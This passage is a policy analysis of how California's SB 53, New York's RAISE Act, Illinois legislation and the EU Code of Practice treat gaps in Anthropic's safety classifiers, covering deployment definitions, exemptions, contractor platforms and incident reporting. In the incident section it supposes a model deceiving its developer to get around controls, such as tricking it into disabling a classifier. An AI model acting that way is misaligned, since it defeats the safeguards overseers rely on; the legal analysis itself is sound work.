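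New York's final RAISE Act left out third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In May 2026, a state senator proposed adding outside verification in *S. 10373* (2026) and minimum standards for frameworks in *S. 10456* (2026). There is little sign that the Act has changed since then. When Public.Law checked its copy of one section on November 10, 2026, the latest revision was still from April 3.

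At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors at the White House on September 29, 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that broke the accord by leaving its classifiers unaudited would face criticism but no legal penalty.

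### Deployment, internal use or neither?

Some state duties depend on whether a developer has "deployed" a model. SB 53 defines this as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access primarily for developing or evaluating the model. New York uses the same definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also excludes access for "researching" the model. That wording is from the version the Senate passed, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendments.

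Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "internal use". The three cases below show where this causes trouble.

| Case | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A public model with no classifier | Deployment | On the market |
| A vetted customer with an exemption | Deployment | On the market, as a version with fewer safeguards |
| Contractors on a feedback platform | Probably not deployment, and possibly not internal use either | In use |

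A developer that releases a frontier model to the public without a classifier must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks, no later than release. Small models are the most likely to go without a classifier and to fall below the frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the laws may not cover some of them at all.

It is also unclear whether a developer that later removes a classifier needs a new report. SB 53 requires one for a "substantially modified version" of a model, and lets developers set their own criteria for substantial modification in their frameworks. A developer could argue that the classifier is separate software, so removing it doesn't change the model.

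**Giving a vetted customer an exemption counts as deployment.** A pharmaceutical company that uses Claude to study viruses, for example, is a third party whose main purpose is not to develop or evaluate Claude. Even Illinois's exclusion for research probably doesn't apply, because it covers research on the model, not research that uses it.

SB 53 requires developers to publish only "generally applicable" restrictions on use, so the public might never learn from the report about an individual exemption. Under the Code, the developer would have to describe the less restricted version to the AI Office.

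Government customers are partly outside the California law. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Both provisions could apply to Claude Gov.

Contractors on a feedback platform rated Claude's answers so that Anthropic could improve its models, so their work probably falls under the exclusion for development. But it isn't clear that their work was internal use, since they worked for outside vendors. The development exclusion should also cover outside testers who run models with the cyber classifiers off.

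If it was internal use, Anthropic would have to include any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk in its confidential summaries to the state. If it was neither deployment nor internal use, Anthropic would not have to mention the platforms in its public reports or the summaries. Some duties would still apply, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and use as well as its deployment. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, so it applied only to the last few months of Anthropic's eleven-month gap.

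The Code is clearer here. It defines use as use by the developer "or other actors", so the contractors' unguarded version would belong in the Model Report.

### Does a silent failure have to go in an incident report?

A classifier can stop running without anyone getting hurt. None of the state laws seems to require an incident report when this happens, whether the failure affects the public, a vetted customer or contractors. All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which appears for Illinois in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. It covers:

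- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only deception by the model can qualify as a reportable incident without any actual harm. A developer might have to file a report within days if a model tricked it into disabling a classifier, but might never have to file one if an engineer's mistake disabled the same classifier for a year. California's legislators deliberately narrowed the definition, with amendments that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee.

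The Code also bases its deadlines on harm. A developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Claude's break-ins at real companies during cyber tests might count as serious breaches, though the Code doesn't specify how serious a breach has to be. They appear to have fallen far short of California's $1 billion threshold.

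A classifier failure that harms nobody could still be a "near miss" under the Code, meaning a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses don't need their own incident report, but they can be a reason to update the Model Report. It is unclear whether a gap counts as a near miss if nobody seems to have exploited it. A signatory in Anthropic's position would probably need to update its report anyway, because the gap undermined its February argument about known weapons.

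The ban on misleading statements could matter more than the rules on incidents. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading claims about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that says its classifiers cover all its traffic, and mistakenly believes it, is acting in good faith. Whether the claim was reasonable might depend on how carefully it checked, and a court could be sceptical if the company's inventory left out the contractor platforms. Once the company discovers the gap, it can't repeat the claim in good faith, but SB 53 doesn't expressly require it to correct what it has already published.
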